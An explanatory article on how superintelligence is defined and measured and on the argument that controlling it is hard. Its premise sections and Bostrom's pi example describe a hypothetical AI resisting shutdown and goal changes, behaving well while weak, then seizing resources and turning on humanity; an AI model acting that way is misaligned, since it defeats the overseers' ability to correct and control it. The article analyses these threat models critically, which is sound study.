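# Superintelligence: how it is defined and why controlling it is thought to be unusually hard

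## What the argument claims and the terms it uses

A superintelligence is a hypothetical intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all cognitive domains, including science, engineering, planning, negotiation and persuasion. Writers on the subject mostly have machines in mind, and they call a superintelligent computer system an artificial superintelligence, or ASI. Since the 1950s, some mathematicians, philosophers and computer scientists have warned that such a system could arrive quickly, have almost any goal, and prove impossible for its makers to confine or correct. Critics reply that the argument oversimplifies intelligence or exaggerates how far a machine could improve itself.

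### Origin of the idea

In 1951, the British mathematician Alan Turing forecast that thinking machines would soon "outstrip our feeble powers", and that people would then have to expect them to take control (quoted in Muehlhauser 2012, *AI Risk & Opportunity*, a timeline of early arguments).

In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), the statistician I. J. Good imagined an "ultraintelligent machine" that could far surpass any human in every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of those activities, it could build still better machines. Good was in favour of building one, and he began his abstract by claiming that human survival depends on doing so early. He called it the last invention that people need ever make, provided, as Gizmodo quotes him, that the machine is docile enough to tell people how to keep it under control. Much of the later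 literature is about that condition.

Academics mostly ignored the idea for the next four decades. When the philosopher David Chalmers took it up in *The Singularity* (2010), he found that most of the discussion had taken place in internet forums, popular books and workshops. One participant, the self-taught American writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, extrapolated the growth of computing speed in his 1996 essay "Staring at the Singularity" and predicted a singularity, or runaway rise in machine intelligence, by 2021. The essay is now labelled "obsolete", and Chalmers notes that Yudkowsky no longer endorses the estimate. Yudkowsky later co-founded the Singularity Institute, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). In *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues wrote that the institute aimed to reduce the risk of catastrophe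 from the "intelligence explosion" that Good had described.

The current meaning of "superintelligence" comes largely from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. In *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, Bostrom (1998) used the word for an intellect much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field, and argued that machines would reach that level within the first third of the 21st century. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, he brought together for general readers several questions that earlier writers had mostly treated separately: how such a system might come about, what it would pursue, and whether anyone could control it.

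Meta rebranded its AI work as Meta Superintelligence Labs in June 2025, and Microsoft announced its own superintelligence team that November. Fortune (2025) called the label "better marketing than science" because no such system existed at the time. Campaigners and legislators also took up the word. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of the neural networks behind current AI, joined a call to prohibit the development of superintelligence. Senator Bernie Sanders's office (2026) later quoted that call in a draft bill on data centres. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, which Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed in September 2026, would outlaw superintelligence altogether.

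### Agents, goals and kinds of AI system

*A survey of research questions for robust and beneficial AI* uses "agent" to mean a system that perceives its environment and acts in it, and "intelligence" to mean, roughly, an agent's ability to make good decisions, plans or inferences. This definition of an agent is broad enough to include a chess program or a self-driving car. A language model that answers a single question barely acts, but it becomes an agent in a fuller sense once its developers let it run code, search the web and choose its next step based on the results.

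An agent pursues a final goal for its own sake and an instrumental goal only as a means to another goal. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, gives the example of filing a tax return. Hardly anyone wants to do this for its own sake, but people do it to avoid trouble that would interfere with the things they care about.

A machine's goal, in this sense, is the outcome it steers towards, whether or not the machine has feelings. Bostrom allows that a system might be so alien in construction that it had no clear counterpart to human beliefs and desires, and could still direct its behaviour towards an end. Chalmers similarly measures intelligence only by behaviour for the purposes of his argument. He points out that a system that produces superintelligent outputs will transform the world whether or not it is conscious.

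Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a system roughly as capable as a typical human across most cognitive tasks. Fortune (2025) described the term as vague, and companies do use it loosely, but nearly everyone places superintelligence somewhere beyond AGI. A narrow superhuman system beats all humans in one domain but has no general ability. One example is AlphaGo Zero, a DeepMind program that could only play the board game Go. According to MIRI's *The Problem* (2024), it learned in three days to play better than any human, starting with no knowledge of the game and without access to records of human games.

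Current general-purpose systems fit neither description neatly. A frontier model, meaning one of the most capable general AI models at a given date, is far above humans on some tasks and below them on others. Researchers often call this unevenness jaggedness. MIRI expects it of weak AI, and expects strong AI to fall well outside the human range.

Developers make a frontier model in two main stages. The first, pretraining, starts with a neural network, a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values called weights. Developers run an enormous body of text through the network, which repeatedly predicts the next fragment of a word. After every batch of predictions, an algorithm adjusts the weights slightly to make the correct fragments more probable. Grammar, facts and some forms of reasoning all help with prediction, so the network acquires a good deal of each, but at this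 stage it only continues the text it is given.

The second stage turns the network into an assistant or an agent. Human raters compare answers and mark the better one, another model scores answers against written principles, or a program checks whether code runs or a calculation is correct. The training algorithm then makes the high-scoring kinds of behaviour more likely. Developers choose the data and the scoring, but they don't program a goal into the model directly. The resulting network has dispositions that scored well in training, which may not be exactly the ones the developers intended.

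### The five premises

Authors arrange the argument about superintelligence in different ways, but most versions rest on five claims.

1. Systems far above humans across cognitive domains are possible.
2. Such systems may arrive too fast for institutions to adapt.
3. The intelligence of a system does not settle its goals.
4. Most goals give a capable agent reasons to gain power and to resist correction.
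5. Neither confining such a system nor supplying it with human values is reliable, and a failure may be irreversible.

The conclusion is that building a superintelligence carries a serious risk of a permanent loss of human control, which could result in human extinction. Proponents differ a good deal on how serious the risk is. *Nick Bostrom's "Superintelligence"*, a Karlsruhe Institute of Technology reconstruction of the 2014 book's central argument, describes existential catastrophe as "a plausible default outcome" of an intelligence explosion. MIRI expects human extinction if a superintelligence is built with anything like present understanding or methods.

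Premise 1 is in effect the claim that human ability is not an upper limit. MIRI argues for it partly on physical grounds. Transistors can switch states at least ten million times faster than neurons can fire. The width of the human birth canal limited the evolution of larger brains, whereas a developer who wants ten times the computing power can sometimes connect ten times as many processors.

Premise 2 concerns speed, which is separate from the date. Chalmers wrote in 2010 that he would be surprised to see human-level AI within three decades. He also thought that once it existed, systems more intelligent than any human would follow within decades, and superintelligence within decades after that, perhaps within years. MIRI gives a much earlier date and a similarly short interval. Its researchers would be moderately surprised if AI more capable than any human were still twenty years off. Someone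 could expect superintelligence only in the distant future and still think the final advance to it would be too quick for legislatures, regulators and safety researchers to keep up.

Bostrom's orthogonality thesis is the claim that a system's intelligence puts almost no limit on what its final goal could be. Even a very intelligent system could have a goal as odd by human standards as counting grains of sand. He adds in a note that this is a claim about logical possibility. It leaves open how hard it would be in practice to give a superintelligence a particular goal, such as one that respects human interests.

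Premise 4 is Bostrom's instrumental convergence thesis, the claim that agents with very different final goals would pursue similar means. He lists five such means: staying in existence, keeping one's final goals unchanged, improving one's own thinking, developing better technology, and acquiring resources. Resistance to correction follows mainly from the second. If someone rewrites an agent's goals tomorrow, the agent will stop working towards the goals it has today, so the rewriting is a loss when judged by today's goals.

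Premise 5 covers the two broad ways people might keep such a system safe. Capability control means limiting what a system can do, whatever its goals, for instance by cutting its outside connections or keeping a way to switch it off. Value loading means giving it goals that match what people value or intend. Many researchers now discuss value loading under the term "alignment", which refers both to the work of making a system's goals and conduct match its developers' or users' intentions and to the state in which they match.

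Bostrom illustrates the argument with a superintelligence whose only final goal is to calculate the decimal places of pi. That goal does not involve people, and intelligence alone would not make the system care about them. It could calculate more decimals with more computers, so it has a reason to acquire computers, energy and raw material, with no obvious stopping point. People could switch it off or change its goal, so it also has a reason to prevent them from doing so. While it is weak, its best course may be to cooperate and do useful work for its makers. If it later expects to calculate more decimals by destroying humanity than by cooperating, its behaviour changes at once. None of this requires malice, faulty reasoning or a change of goal. Its makers could therefore have learned little from its early good behaviour about how it would act later.

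### What the conclusion needs

The conclusion depends on premise 1. If nothing can far exceed humans across domains, AI may still do great harm through misuse, accidents or narrow systems, but showing this would need a different argument.

Premise 2 is different because a slow arrival would weaken the argument without refuting it. Developers would have years to study systems slightly more capable than themselves, and governments would have time to write and enforce rules. But if this work still failed to produce a reliable means of control, the danger would be the same when the system finally came. A critic who shows only that progress will be gradual has shown that the conclusion is less likely, perhaps much less, but has not refuted the other four premises.

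The argument also works with weaker versions of premises 3 and 4. It requires only that high intelligence does not guarantee goals that are safe for people, not that it can accompany any goal at all. The behavior that most imaginable goals would lead to is also irrelevant if training tends to produce goals of a different kind. However, the orthogonality thesis alone does not establish how likely a superintelligence is to have bad goals. The thesis is a claim about logical possibility, so MIRI's assertion that such systems are very likely to pursue the wrong goals needs further evidence about how training works, specifically about value loading.

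Under premise 5, proponents have to show that both confinement and value loading are unreliable, because a reliable method of either would be enough to defeat the conclusion. The clause about irreversibility is also necessary. If people could recover from each failure and learn from it, the argument would imply a series of accidents, some of them terrible, but no permanent loss of control.

Some versions spell out two assumptions that the five premises leave implicit. MIRI puts under a separate heading the claim that a superintelligence would behave in a goal-oriented way, since a system without goals would have no instrumental goals either. The Karlsruhe reconstruction includes the claim that a superintelligence would be able to take control of any resources on earth, including humans. Without some such assumption, an agent might have good reason to seek power but be unable to get it. All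 versions also assume that somebody builds the system. Chalmers qualifies each step of his argument with "absent defeaters". A defeater is anything that stops intelligent systems from using their capacity to create others, such as war, lack of interest, or deliberate prevention.

The definition of "intelligence" matters more to some premises than to others. Premises 1 and 2 need intelligence to come in degrees and to be comparable between very different systems. Chalmers says that his version assumes this, and that the idea of a more-than-human AI does not make sense without it. Premise 3 relies on a narrower meaning. Bostrom takes intelligence as skill at prediction, planning and means-end reasoning, and he distinguishes it from richer notions of rationality on which a fully rational agent might also have to recognise moral truths and act on them. If the definition includes moral understanding,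 intelligence may determine some of a system's goals. Bostrom leaves it out because he wants to predict what systems will do, and a system could lack moral understanding and still be very powerful. Premise 4 also requires skill at means-end reasoning, because an agent acts on an instrumental reason only if it can work out that the reason exists. Premise 5 depends least on the definition and most on engineering questions about what a particular system can do to its safeguards and how well a training method shapes its goals.

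The word therefore means both performance across domains and skill in choosing means to ends. A system with a high level of one would probably have a high level of the other, but it might not, and Bostrom concedes that an agent might be superintelligent without full instrumental rationality in every domain. "Virtually all" domains allows for exceptions, and long-range planning could be one. A system that was weak at long-range planning could then satisfy premise 1, but the reasoning behind premise 4 would apply to it only weakly.

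## Superintelligence defined by performance across domains

Definitions of superintelligence usually compare a system's performance with that of people, domain by domain. In 1965 Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that "can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". This definition allows no exceptions, so a machine that outdid every living scientist and strategist but wrote slightly worse poems than the best living poet would not qualify.

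Bostrom relaxed the requirement in 1998 to "practically every field", including scientific creativity, general wisdom and social skills. A machine that was only better at calculation would therefore not qualify. Good had earlier given people the advantage in imagination and machines in routine calculation, according to organism.earth's *All quotes from Irving John Good's*, a page of extracts from his paper.

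In the online magazine Edge in 2009, Bostrom described a system that "vastly outperforms the best human brains in every significant cognitive domain". His best-known definition is in his 2014 book, which calls a system superintelligent if it "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans in virtually all domains of interest". *Superintelligence Reading Group*, a set of notes for people working through the book, quotes this definition and says later chapters will clear up its vagueness, which they do only in part. In a lecture critical of Bostrom, the computer scientist Yorick Wilks (2019) quotes another of his descriptions, of intellects that "greatly outperform the best current human minds across many very general cognitive domains", and adds that Bostrom concedes it is vague.

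### The 2014 definition, clause by clause

Bostrom does not quantify "greatly", and he judges intelligence on an unusually wide scale. He writes that, on a less parochial view, a dumb person and a clever one have "nearly indistinguishable minds" (quoted in organism.earth's *All quotes from Nick Bostrom’s*). By that measure, a machine could be as far ahead of Einstein as Einstein was ahead of an average physics student and still not be greatly ahead of humans.

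*How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* (2016) draws on research into human expertise to consider how far AI could surpass the best humans. It concludes that prediction has limits, but that AI could still improve substantially on human thinking and might master domains that are currently too hard for people.

*How smart could a superintelligence get?*, an online supplement to a 2025 book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, argues that small intellectual advantages can bring large practical ones, and gives the Spanish conquistadors as an example. The example is imperfect because smallpox and local allies also helped the Spanish. But if the general point is right, a system could become dangerous well before it was far ahead of anyone.

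The phrase "of humans" could mean typical humans or the best ones. The second reading is more natural, since Good's definition, Bostrom's earlier versions and the wording Wilks quotes all refer to the best humans. It is also much more demanding, because one machine has to beat a different specialist in every field.

It is also unclear which tools the humans may use. In his essay for Edge, Bostrom counts notepads and spreadsheets as aids that boost people's "effective intelligence". If they may use any tool, they may use the AI system itself, and no system could outperform people who have access to it. The comparison therefore makes sense only if the people have ordinary tools but not the system being assessed.

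It is also unclear whether a superintelligence must outperform one person or many. A machine that was better than every individual physicist might still discover less than all physicists together. The larger group is often the relevant comparison for questions about control, because a system that tried to take power would face governments and companies. *Superintelligence 8*, the notes on the book's chapter about cognitive superpowers, uses a threshold at which an AI substantially exceeds the combined capabilities of the rest of global civilisation. Some later standards fall between one person and all of humanity, and compare the system with a group of experts.

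No one has the authority to decide which domains are "of interest". An employer would list paid work, and a security agency would put hacking and deception near the top. The number of domains also depends on how finely they are divided. Someone who treats each branch of mathematics as a domain and all of social life as one more will get a different count from someone who does the reverse. Some critics go further and deny that intelligence is a single scale. The argument about losing control depends mostly on domains that help a system gain power or escape correction, such as planning, persuasion, computer security and AI research, so a machine's weakness at poetry would make little difference to it.

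### Yudkowsky's ladder

Yudkowsky (2016), in *Superintelligent*, avoids some of this vagueness by grading a machine separately in each domain. His five levels, from the bottom up, are:

- **Subhuman**, or infrahuman: worse than most humans.
- **Par-human**: about as good as most humans, better in some places and worse in others.
- **Weakly superhuman**: better than all humans most of the time, and better than most humans all of the time.
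- **Strongly superhuman**: better than all humans by a significant margin.
- **Optimal**: as good as it is possible to be.

Yudkowsky defines a superintelligence as strongly superhuman or optimal in every cognitive domain. He includes "optimal" because of games like noughts and crosses. Any attentive adult can learn to play it without mistakes and so always get at least a draw. No machine can beat such a player within the rules, however intelligent it is. If a superintelligence had to outperform people in every domain, this game alone would make superintelligence logically impossible. The definition therefore lets a superintelligence merely match people where no better performance is possible. This also covers guessing the tosses of a fair coin, where nobody can expect to be right more than half the time.

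Yudkowsky adds that a superintelligence that badly wanted to win a real game of tic-tac-toe might sabotage the other player. No strategy on the board can force a better result than a draw, but the physical setting offers many other ways to win.

Even a system at the highest level need not know everything. In Yudkowsky's example, a superintelligence could wrongly estimate the number of hydrogen atoms in the Sun, but a person shouldn't be able to predict that it will guess 10 per cent too low because hydrogen atoms are light. The superintelligence would also know that they are light, and would already have allowed for it.

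Arbital's *Infrahuman, par-human, superhuman, efficient, optimal* compares a machine with its programmers or operators instead of with all humans. In 1966, a human master could do anything a chess program could. By 1986, programs were still clearly weaker than a master but sometimes found surprising moves. Comparing a machine with its operators is more useful for supervision, because they have to judge whether its moves are good. A system could be far weaker than the best human in a field and still surpass its operators.

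### Speed, numbers and quality

Bostrom's book describes three forms that superintelligence could take. Pablo, in the Effective Altruism Forum wiki entry *Speed superintelligence*, defines the speed form as a system that can do what a typical human mind can do, but much faster. The wiki's entry *Collective superintelligence* defines the collective form as a system of many smaller intellects that together far outperform any existing cognitive system across many very general domains. Pablo and Leo, in *Quality superintelligence*, define the quality form as a system that is at least as fast as a typical human mind and qualitatively much more intelligent. Bostrom compares this difference in quality to the difference between humans and other animals.

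Bostrom's simplest example of speed is a whole brain emulation, a computer simulation built from a detailed scan of a brain. Milan (2024) reproduces his figures in *On the potential of superfast minds*. At 10,000 times the speed of a biological brain, the emulation could read a book in a few seconds and write a PhD thesis in an afternoon. At a million times, it could do a thousand years of intellectual work in one working day. The arithmetic is roughly right. A four-hour afternoon at 10,000 times speed is equivalent to 40,000 hours, or about twenty years of full-time work, and an eight-hour day at a million times speed is equivalent to about nine hundred years without a break. Bostrom also says a dropped teacup would seem to take several hours to reach the carpet, but this is too long. A one-metre fall lasts about 0.45 seconds, which would seem like an hour and a quarter at 10,000 times speed.

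Such speeds would need a lot of hardware. In 1998 Bostrom estimated the human brain's computing power at 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁷ operations per second, so an emulation running 10,000 times faster would need 10¹⁸ to 10²¹. The case that this is feasible rests on transistors being much faster than neurons. *How smart could a superintelligence get?* allows a thousand transistor operations for each neural operation, which still leaves a 10,000-fold speedup from a ten-million-fold gap. But fast components don't guarantee a fast mind. Good expected computers to gain a million-fold advantage over the brain in pulse speed, but organism.earth also quotes him as saying that an ultraintelligent machine would probably still need to be "ultraparallel", carrying out a huge number of operations at once.

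The outside world would not speed up either. A three-week laboratory experiment would seem to last about 575 years to a mind running 10,000 times faster than ours. *Superintelligence 5*, the reading-group notes on Bostrom's chapter, mentions that such a mind might partly avoid this problem by being very small or living in a virtual environment. This would help more with mathematics than with biology.

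Whether speed or numbers can substitute for quality depends on whether we count only the tasks a system can do itself, which Bostrom calls its "direct reach", or also whatever it could do after building something better, which he calls its "indirect reach". The three forms of superintelligence differ in direct reach, but Bostrom thinks their indirect reach is the same because each could eventually produce the others.

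One fast mind can usually replace many slower ones. *Superintelligence 5* gives the example of searching for a fact on the internet. One person thinking ten times faster would find it ten times sooner, while ten people searching in parallel would finish only slightly sooner than one. Groups have to divide a task and spend time communicating, and some tasks can't be divided. A group benefits from varied knowledge and approaches, but a single fast mind could try different approaches one after another.

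Having more minds is a less certain substitute for having better ones. Bostrom imagines a planet so populous that 700,000 scientists of the calibre of Newton or Einstein are alive at once, and expects that new ideas would come very quickly there. A commenter on *Superintelligence 5* doubted this. Using four lists of significant advances, the commenter had found that the number of advances per scientist fell by three to four orders of magnitude between 1800 and 2000. The number of scientists had probably risen about as much, so the total number of advances had hardly changed. The commenter, who had not put the analysis online, blamed poor organisation. Others replied that the easy discoveries came first. One of them worked on graphene and had found their own experiments steadily harder. Copies of an AI could be better organised than human scientists, but harder problems would slow a million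 copies and a single fast mind alike.

The strongest doubt about speed comes from Vinge, who asked whether a dog's mind, run very fast for a thousand years of dog life, would ever arrive at a human insight, which seems unlikely. One technical reply is that a person with enough paper and time could carry out the steps of any computer program by hand, including a superintelligent one. But somebody would first have to write the program, and the person following it might understand nothing of what it did. Bostrom's claim about indirect reach therefore holds only if the starting mind is good enough to design a better one, which may be true of a fast human researcher but is not true of a fast dog.

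### Six test cases

The wordings agree on some cases and disagree on others. The table gives the most natural verdict under each.

| Case | Good, 1965 | Bostrom, 1998 | Bostrom, 2014 | Yudkowsky, 2016 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess engine | No | No | No | No |
| Protein-structure predictor | No | No | No | No |
| Emulated person at 10,000 times normal speed | Unclear | Unclear | Yes, as a speed superintelligence | Depends on the person |
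| Large corporation | No | No | No | No |
| Expert level everywhere, above it nowhere | No | No | Only if compared with a typical person | No |
| Superhuman except in one important domain | No | Yes, unless the gap is in a field he names | Yes | No |

Chess engines clearly do not meet the definition. Wikipedia gives the example of Fritz, a program that is much better than people at chess but can do nothing else.

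A protein-structure predictor, such as DeepMind's AlphaFold, predicts the three-dimensional shape a chain of amino acids will fold into. People can't do this by thought alone and have traditionally relied on laboratory methods such as X-ray crystallography. The system is far better than unaided humans at a scientifically important task, but it is still narrow. Wikipedia also records a looser use of "superintelligence" for a property of problem-solving systems, such as translators or engineering assistants, whether or not they act in the world. The predictor might qualify in that sense, but this would not justify applying conclusions about systems that can plan or persuade to it.

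The emulated person is harder to classify. If performance means how much a mind achieves in a fixed time, a 10,000-fold speed-up puts an able person far ahead in almost any domain where thinking is the bottleneck. If it means the best work a mind could produce with no time limit, speed alone changes nothing. Bostrom's 2014 book counts the fast emulation as a superintelligence, but his 1998 phrase "much smarter than the best human brains" fits it badly, especially if the person was ordinary. Speeding up someone with no ear for music, for example, might only increase the number of bad symphonies they compose.

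In 1998, Bostrom excluded companies from his definition of superintelligence because they are not intellects and because they perform much worse than a single brain in many fields. He pointed out that nobody can hold a real-time conversation with the scientific community. *Superintelligence 5* gives the example of someone stealing chewing gum from a branch of the retailer Target. An employee may react at once, but no faster than any other individual would. The company's own intelligence went into the procedures that put the employee there, perhaps over months or years. Existing corporations don't qualify under the later idea of a collective superintelligence either, because a collective has to far outperform every existing cognitive system, and corporations are among those systems. A future firm made up of millions of closely coordinated AI systems might qualify.

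Whether a system at expert level in every field counts as superintelligent depends on which humans it is compared with. No one is an expert in more than a few fields, so the system would outperform any given person in almost every field outside that person's speciality, but it would only match the best specialist in each field. It might not stay at that level for long. Bostrom notes in his Edge essay that artificial intellects are easy to copy and that each copy starts with everything its predecessors knew. Thousands of coordinated copies, or one copy on much faster hardware, might qualify as a collective or speed superintelligence without any improvement in the underlying design.

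The system with one important gap counts as superintelligent under a definition that covers "virtually all" domains, but not under one that covers "all" domains. Whether it would be safer than a system without the gap depends on where the gap is. Weakness in AI research would make it harder for the system to improve itself, while weakness in persuasion would make it harder for the system to recruit human help. The gap might also close, since a system superhuman at everything except persuasion could use its skill in AI research to train a persuasive successor, which is another instance of indirect reach.

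### Consciousness, goals and agency

None of these definitions requires consciousness, and Bostrom's 1998 paper explicitly leaves open whether a superintelligence would be conscious. This does little to weaken arguments about control, which depend on behaviour. Muehlhauser (2012) observes that chess programs already pursue goals without being conscious.

The 2014 definition also does not require a system to have goals, and this omission matters more. A system that answered questions in every field far better than the best specialist, and did nothing between questions, would meet the definition but have no evident reason to acquire more computers or to stop anyone from switching it off. In the Karlsruhe reconstruction of Bostrom's argument, goals first appear in the orthogonality thesis, which is worded on the assumption that the system already pursues some.

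Other definitions include agency. Muehlhauser cites a survey by Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, who found that definitions of intelligence converge on "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". Yudkowsky expects a superintelligent agent to be at least "instrumentally efficient" relative to humans. Suppose the agent is trying to maximise a utility function U, a numerical score of how good an outcome is by the agent's own standards. If a person can think of a policy π₁ with a higher expected score than policy π₀, so that E[U | π₁] > E[U | π₀], we should expect the agent to reject π₀ and choose π₁ or something better that the person has missed. This lets us predict what a superintelligence would avoid doing, but only if it has a utility function. Bostrom's definition doesn't require one, so applying Yudkowsky's reasoning to it adds an assumption.

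Performance across domains arguably brings agency with it. The domains of interest surely include long projects, and a system that ran a company for ten years better than any human executive would have to set itself intermediate goals, notice setbacks and change its plans. That is agent-like behaviour by any standard, but it differs from having a lasting goal of one's own. A system could draw up an excellent ten-year plan on request without having any goal of seeing it carried out. The argument that a superintelligence would resist shutdown assumes that it has such a goal, and the evidence for that has to come from how developers train and use such systems.

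## Measures and legal thresholds for superintelligence

Bostrom's definition does not specify how much better "greatly" means or which domains count. Researchers have tried to specify both with a formula or a scale, while campaigners and legislators need wording that makes clear to developers what they must not build. The resulting standards differ so much that the same system can count as a superintelligence under one and fall far short under another.

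### The Legg-Hutter measure

In *Universal Intelligence* (2007), Legg and Hutter defined intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and turned that definition into a formula. At each step, an agent acts and its environment returns an observation and a reward, a number measuring how well the agent is doing. In one example, a player guesses how many of two tossed coins will land heads, and keeps the coins if the guess is right. If the coins are fair, the best policy is to always guess one head, which wins half the time. If they are biased, an intelligent player will eventually notice and change the guess.

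The agent's score is a weighted sum of its results in every environment:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over all μ in E

- **π** is the agent, a rule that gives the probability of each next action in light of everything that has happened so far.
- **μ** is one environment, a rule that gives the probability of each next observation and reward.
- **E** is the set of all computable environments in which the total reward never exceeds 1.
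- **V(π, μ)** is the total reward that agent π can expect in environment μ.
- **K(μ)** is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it on a chosen "reference machine", an idealised general-purpose computer.
- **2^(−K(μ))** is the environment's weight, which halves with every extra bit of complexity.
- **Υ(π)**, or upsilon, is the agent's universal intelligence, a number between 0 and 1.

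There are infinitely many environments, so they can't all have the same weight. Legg and Hutter give simpler ones more weight, following Occam's razor, the principle that the simplest explanation consistent with the evidence is preferable. In their example, most people continue the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10, although a fourth-degree polynomial also fits these numbers and gives 58 as the next. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) endorses the link between intelligence and decision-making but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor.

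A toy example shows how much the weights matter. Suppose there are only three environments, with shortest descriptions of one, two and three bits, so their weights are 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. A specialist earns 0.9 in the first environment and 0.2 in each of the others. A generalist earns 0.5, 0.8 and 0.8.

- Specialist: (1/2 × 0.9) + (1/4 × 0.2) + (1/8 × 0.2) = 0.525
- Generalist: (1/2 × 0.5) + (1/4 × 0.8) + (1/8 × 0.8) = 0.55

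On a different reference machine, describing the second environment might take three bits, which would change the weights to 1/2, 1/8 and 1/8. The specialist would then score 0.5 and the generalist 0.45, so their order would reverse although neither agent had changed. With the first weight fixed at 1/2, the generalist scores higher only if the other two weights add up to more than 1/3.

Changing the reference machine adds at most a fixed number of bits to any description, equal to the length of a program that lets one machine simulate the other. This hardly matters for a long description, but in the formula ten extra bits divide an environment's weight by 1,024. In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, Leike and Hutter (2015) describe an environment in which one first action brings the maximum reward forever and another brings none, whatever the agent does later. If a reference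 machine gives nearly all the weight to this environment, any agent that starts with the wrong action scores near zero, however capable it is otherwise. They also prove that any computable agent, including one that does nothing, scores close to the maximum on some reference machine. They regard such machines as unnatural, but found no satisfactory account of what a natural one would be.

The measure handles some cases sensibly. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that played world-class chess, gets a very low score because chess is only one fairly complex environment and Deep Blue can do nothing in the others. Legg and Hutter rank it below a very simple learner that keeps a table of which actions have led to rewards and usually repeats the best one. They are much less sure where people would rank. The human brain is specialised for information from the human senses, and they suggest that people might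 not score especially high compared with some learning algorithms. This makes it hard to define superintelligence with the formula, because "far above human" has no numerical meaning until someone can place humans on the scale.

Nobody can compute the score exactly, because it depends on Kolmogorov complexity, which no program can compute in general. Legg and Veness (2011) therefore say in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* that building a practical test from the score is not straightforward.

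### AIXI, the upper limit

The agent with the highest possible score is AIXI, which Hutter designed before he and Legg published the measure. AIXI treats every computable environment as a hypothesis about its world and uses the weights 2^(−K(μ)) as initial probabilities. After each observation, it raises the probability of the hypotheses that predicted the observation well and lowers that of the others. It then considers all possible future interactions and takes the action with the highest expected reward.

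AIXI is a mathematical object that no computer can run. Even if Kolmogorov complexity were computable, calculating the expected rewards would be infeasible in practice. But Leike and Hutter prove that computable agents can get arbitrarily close to AIXI's score. If later rewards count for less and less, a program can store AIXI's choices for many early steps in a table and do anything afterwards. The proof shows that such a table exists, but not how to find its contents.

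AIXI is also optimal only on average. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) notes that agents with built-in knowledge of Earth can outperform AIXI on Earth, and that nobody would want to ride in a self-driving car operated by AIXI. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report whose authors include Legg and Hutter, answers that AIXI is a learning algorithm, so a fair comparison would first give it the same training data as its rival. A specialised system might still do better on a fixed set of tests, but AIXI would overtake it as the range of tasks grew.

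The DeepMind report uses the measure to support the idea that intelligence forms a continuum, with human-level AGI at one point, ASI well above it and AIXI at the end. It does not try to calculate any agent's score. Leike and Hutter's result complicates even this modest use, because the order of two agents on the continuum can depend on the reference machine. Genewein and colleagues acknowledge that the choice of reference machine may matter in practice. They say the measure could be restricted to tasks of human interest, but that a strict restriction would invalidate many of AIXI's guarantees.

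### Scales based on human performance

Other researchers compare AI systems directly with people. Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023) grade a system's performance separately from its generality in *Position*, a Google DeepMind paper usually known as "Levels of AGI". An "emerging" system, at level 1, performs about as well as an unskilled person or slightly better. "Competent", "expert" and "virtuoso" systems reach the 50th, 90th and 99th percentiles of skilled adults, and a "superhuman" system, at level 5, outperforms everyone.

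A system can reach each level in one narrow area or in general. *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (2024) reproduces the resulting grid, which lists the chess engine Stockfish and the protein-structure predictor AlphaFold as superhuman narrow AI. At the same level, the grid lists ASI as general AI and marks it "not yet achieved". Level 5 does not require a system to "greatly" exceed human performance, as Bostrom's definition does, so a system slightly better than the best person at every task would qualify. Fletcher and Vu Khan (2026), in *Pathways to AGI*, object that the scale does not specify which tasks should count or how to sample them.

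Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, choose their tasks from the psychology of human intelligence. They define AGI as AI that matches or exceeds the "cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". Their framework follows the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists derived from statistical patterns in more than a century of ability tests. It divides cognition into ten areas, each worth 10 per cent of the total:

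| Area | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | 4% | 10% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | 2% | 4% |
| Long-term memory storage | 0% | 0% |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4% | 4% |
| Visual processing | 0% | 4% |
| Auditory processing | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | 3% | 3% |
| **Total** | **27%** | **57%** |

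The total can hide a serious weakness. Hendrycks and colleagues note that a system with no long-term memory could still score 90 per cent, although this kind of amnesia would severely limit what it could do. They therefore recommend publishing all ten scores. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) replaces the simple average with a method that penalises uneven scores, which gives GPT-5 only about 24 per cent. A geometric mean, the tenth root of the ten scores multiplied together, would give GPT-5 zero because it scored zero for memory storage.

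*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) questions whether an item from a human test measures the same property in a machine. A person who can recite a long list of digits probably has a good working memory in general. The same result may mean something else for a model that has the whole list in its input. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), Google DeepMind's follow-up to "Levels of AGI", argues that existing tests are too narrow and their comparisons with people too weak. It proposes a list of the cognitive abilities that an AGI should match.

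The AGI score can't measure superintelligence, because each area has a maximum score. GPT-5 already had full marks in mathematics, so no later mathematical discovery by an AI could raise that part of the score. Hendrycks and colleagues use Bostrom's 2014 wording to define superintelligence. They also define several kinds of AI by capability, including systems able to engineer a pandemic or conduct sophisticated cyberattacks on infrastructure, and note that some strategically important kinds could arrive before AGI.

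### DeepMind's standard for ASI

Genewein and colleagues set a much higher threshold. An ASI would have to outperform large groups of human experts at virtually all tasks in virtually all domains of human activity. They imagine tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts, about as many as work in an entire specialised research field or a large corporation, spending ten years on a single problem with the technology and cultural resources of 2010. The group would put in at least 100,000 person-years of work, and the ASI should reliably do better in a year or less.

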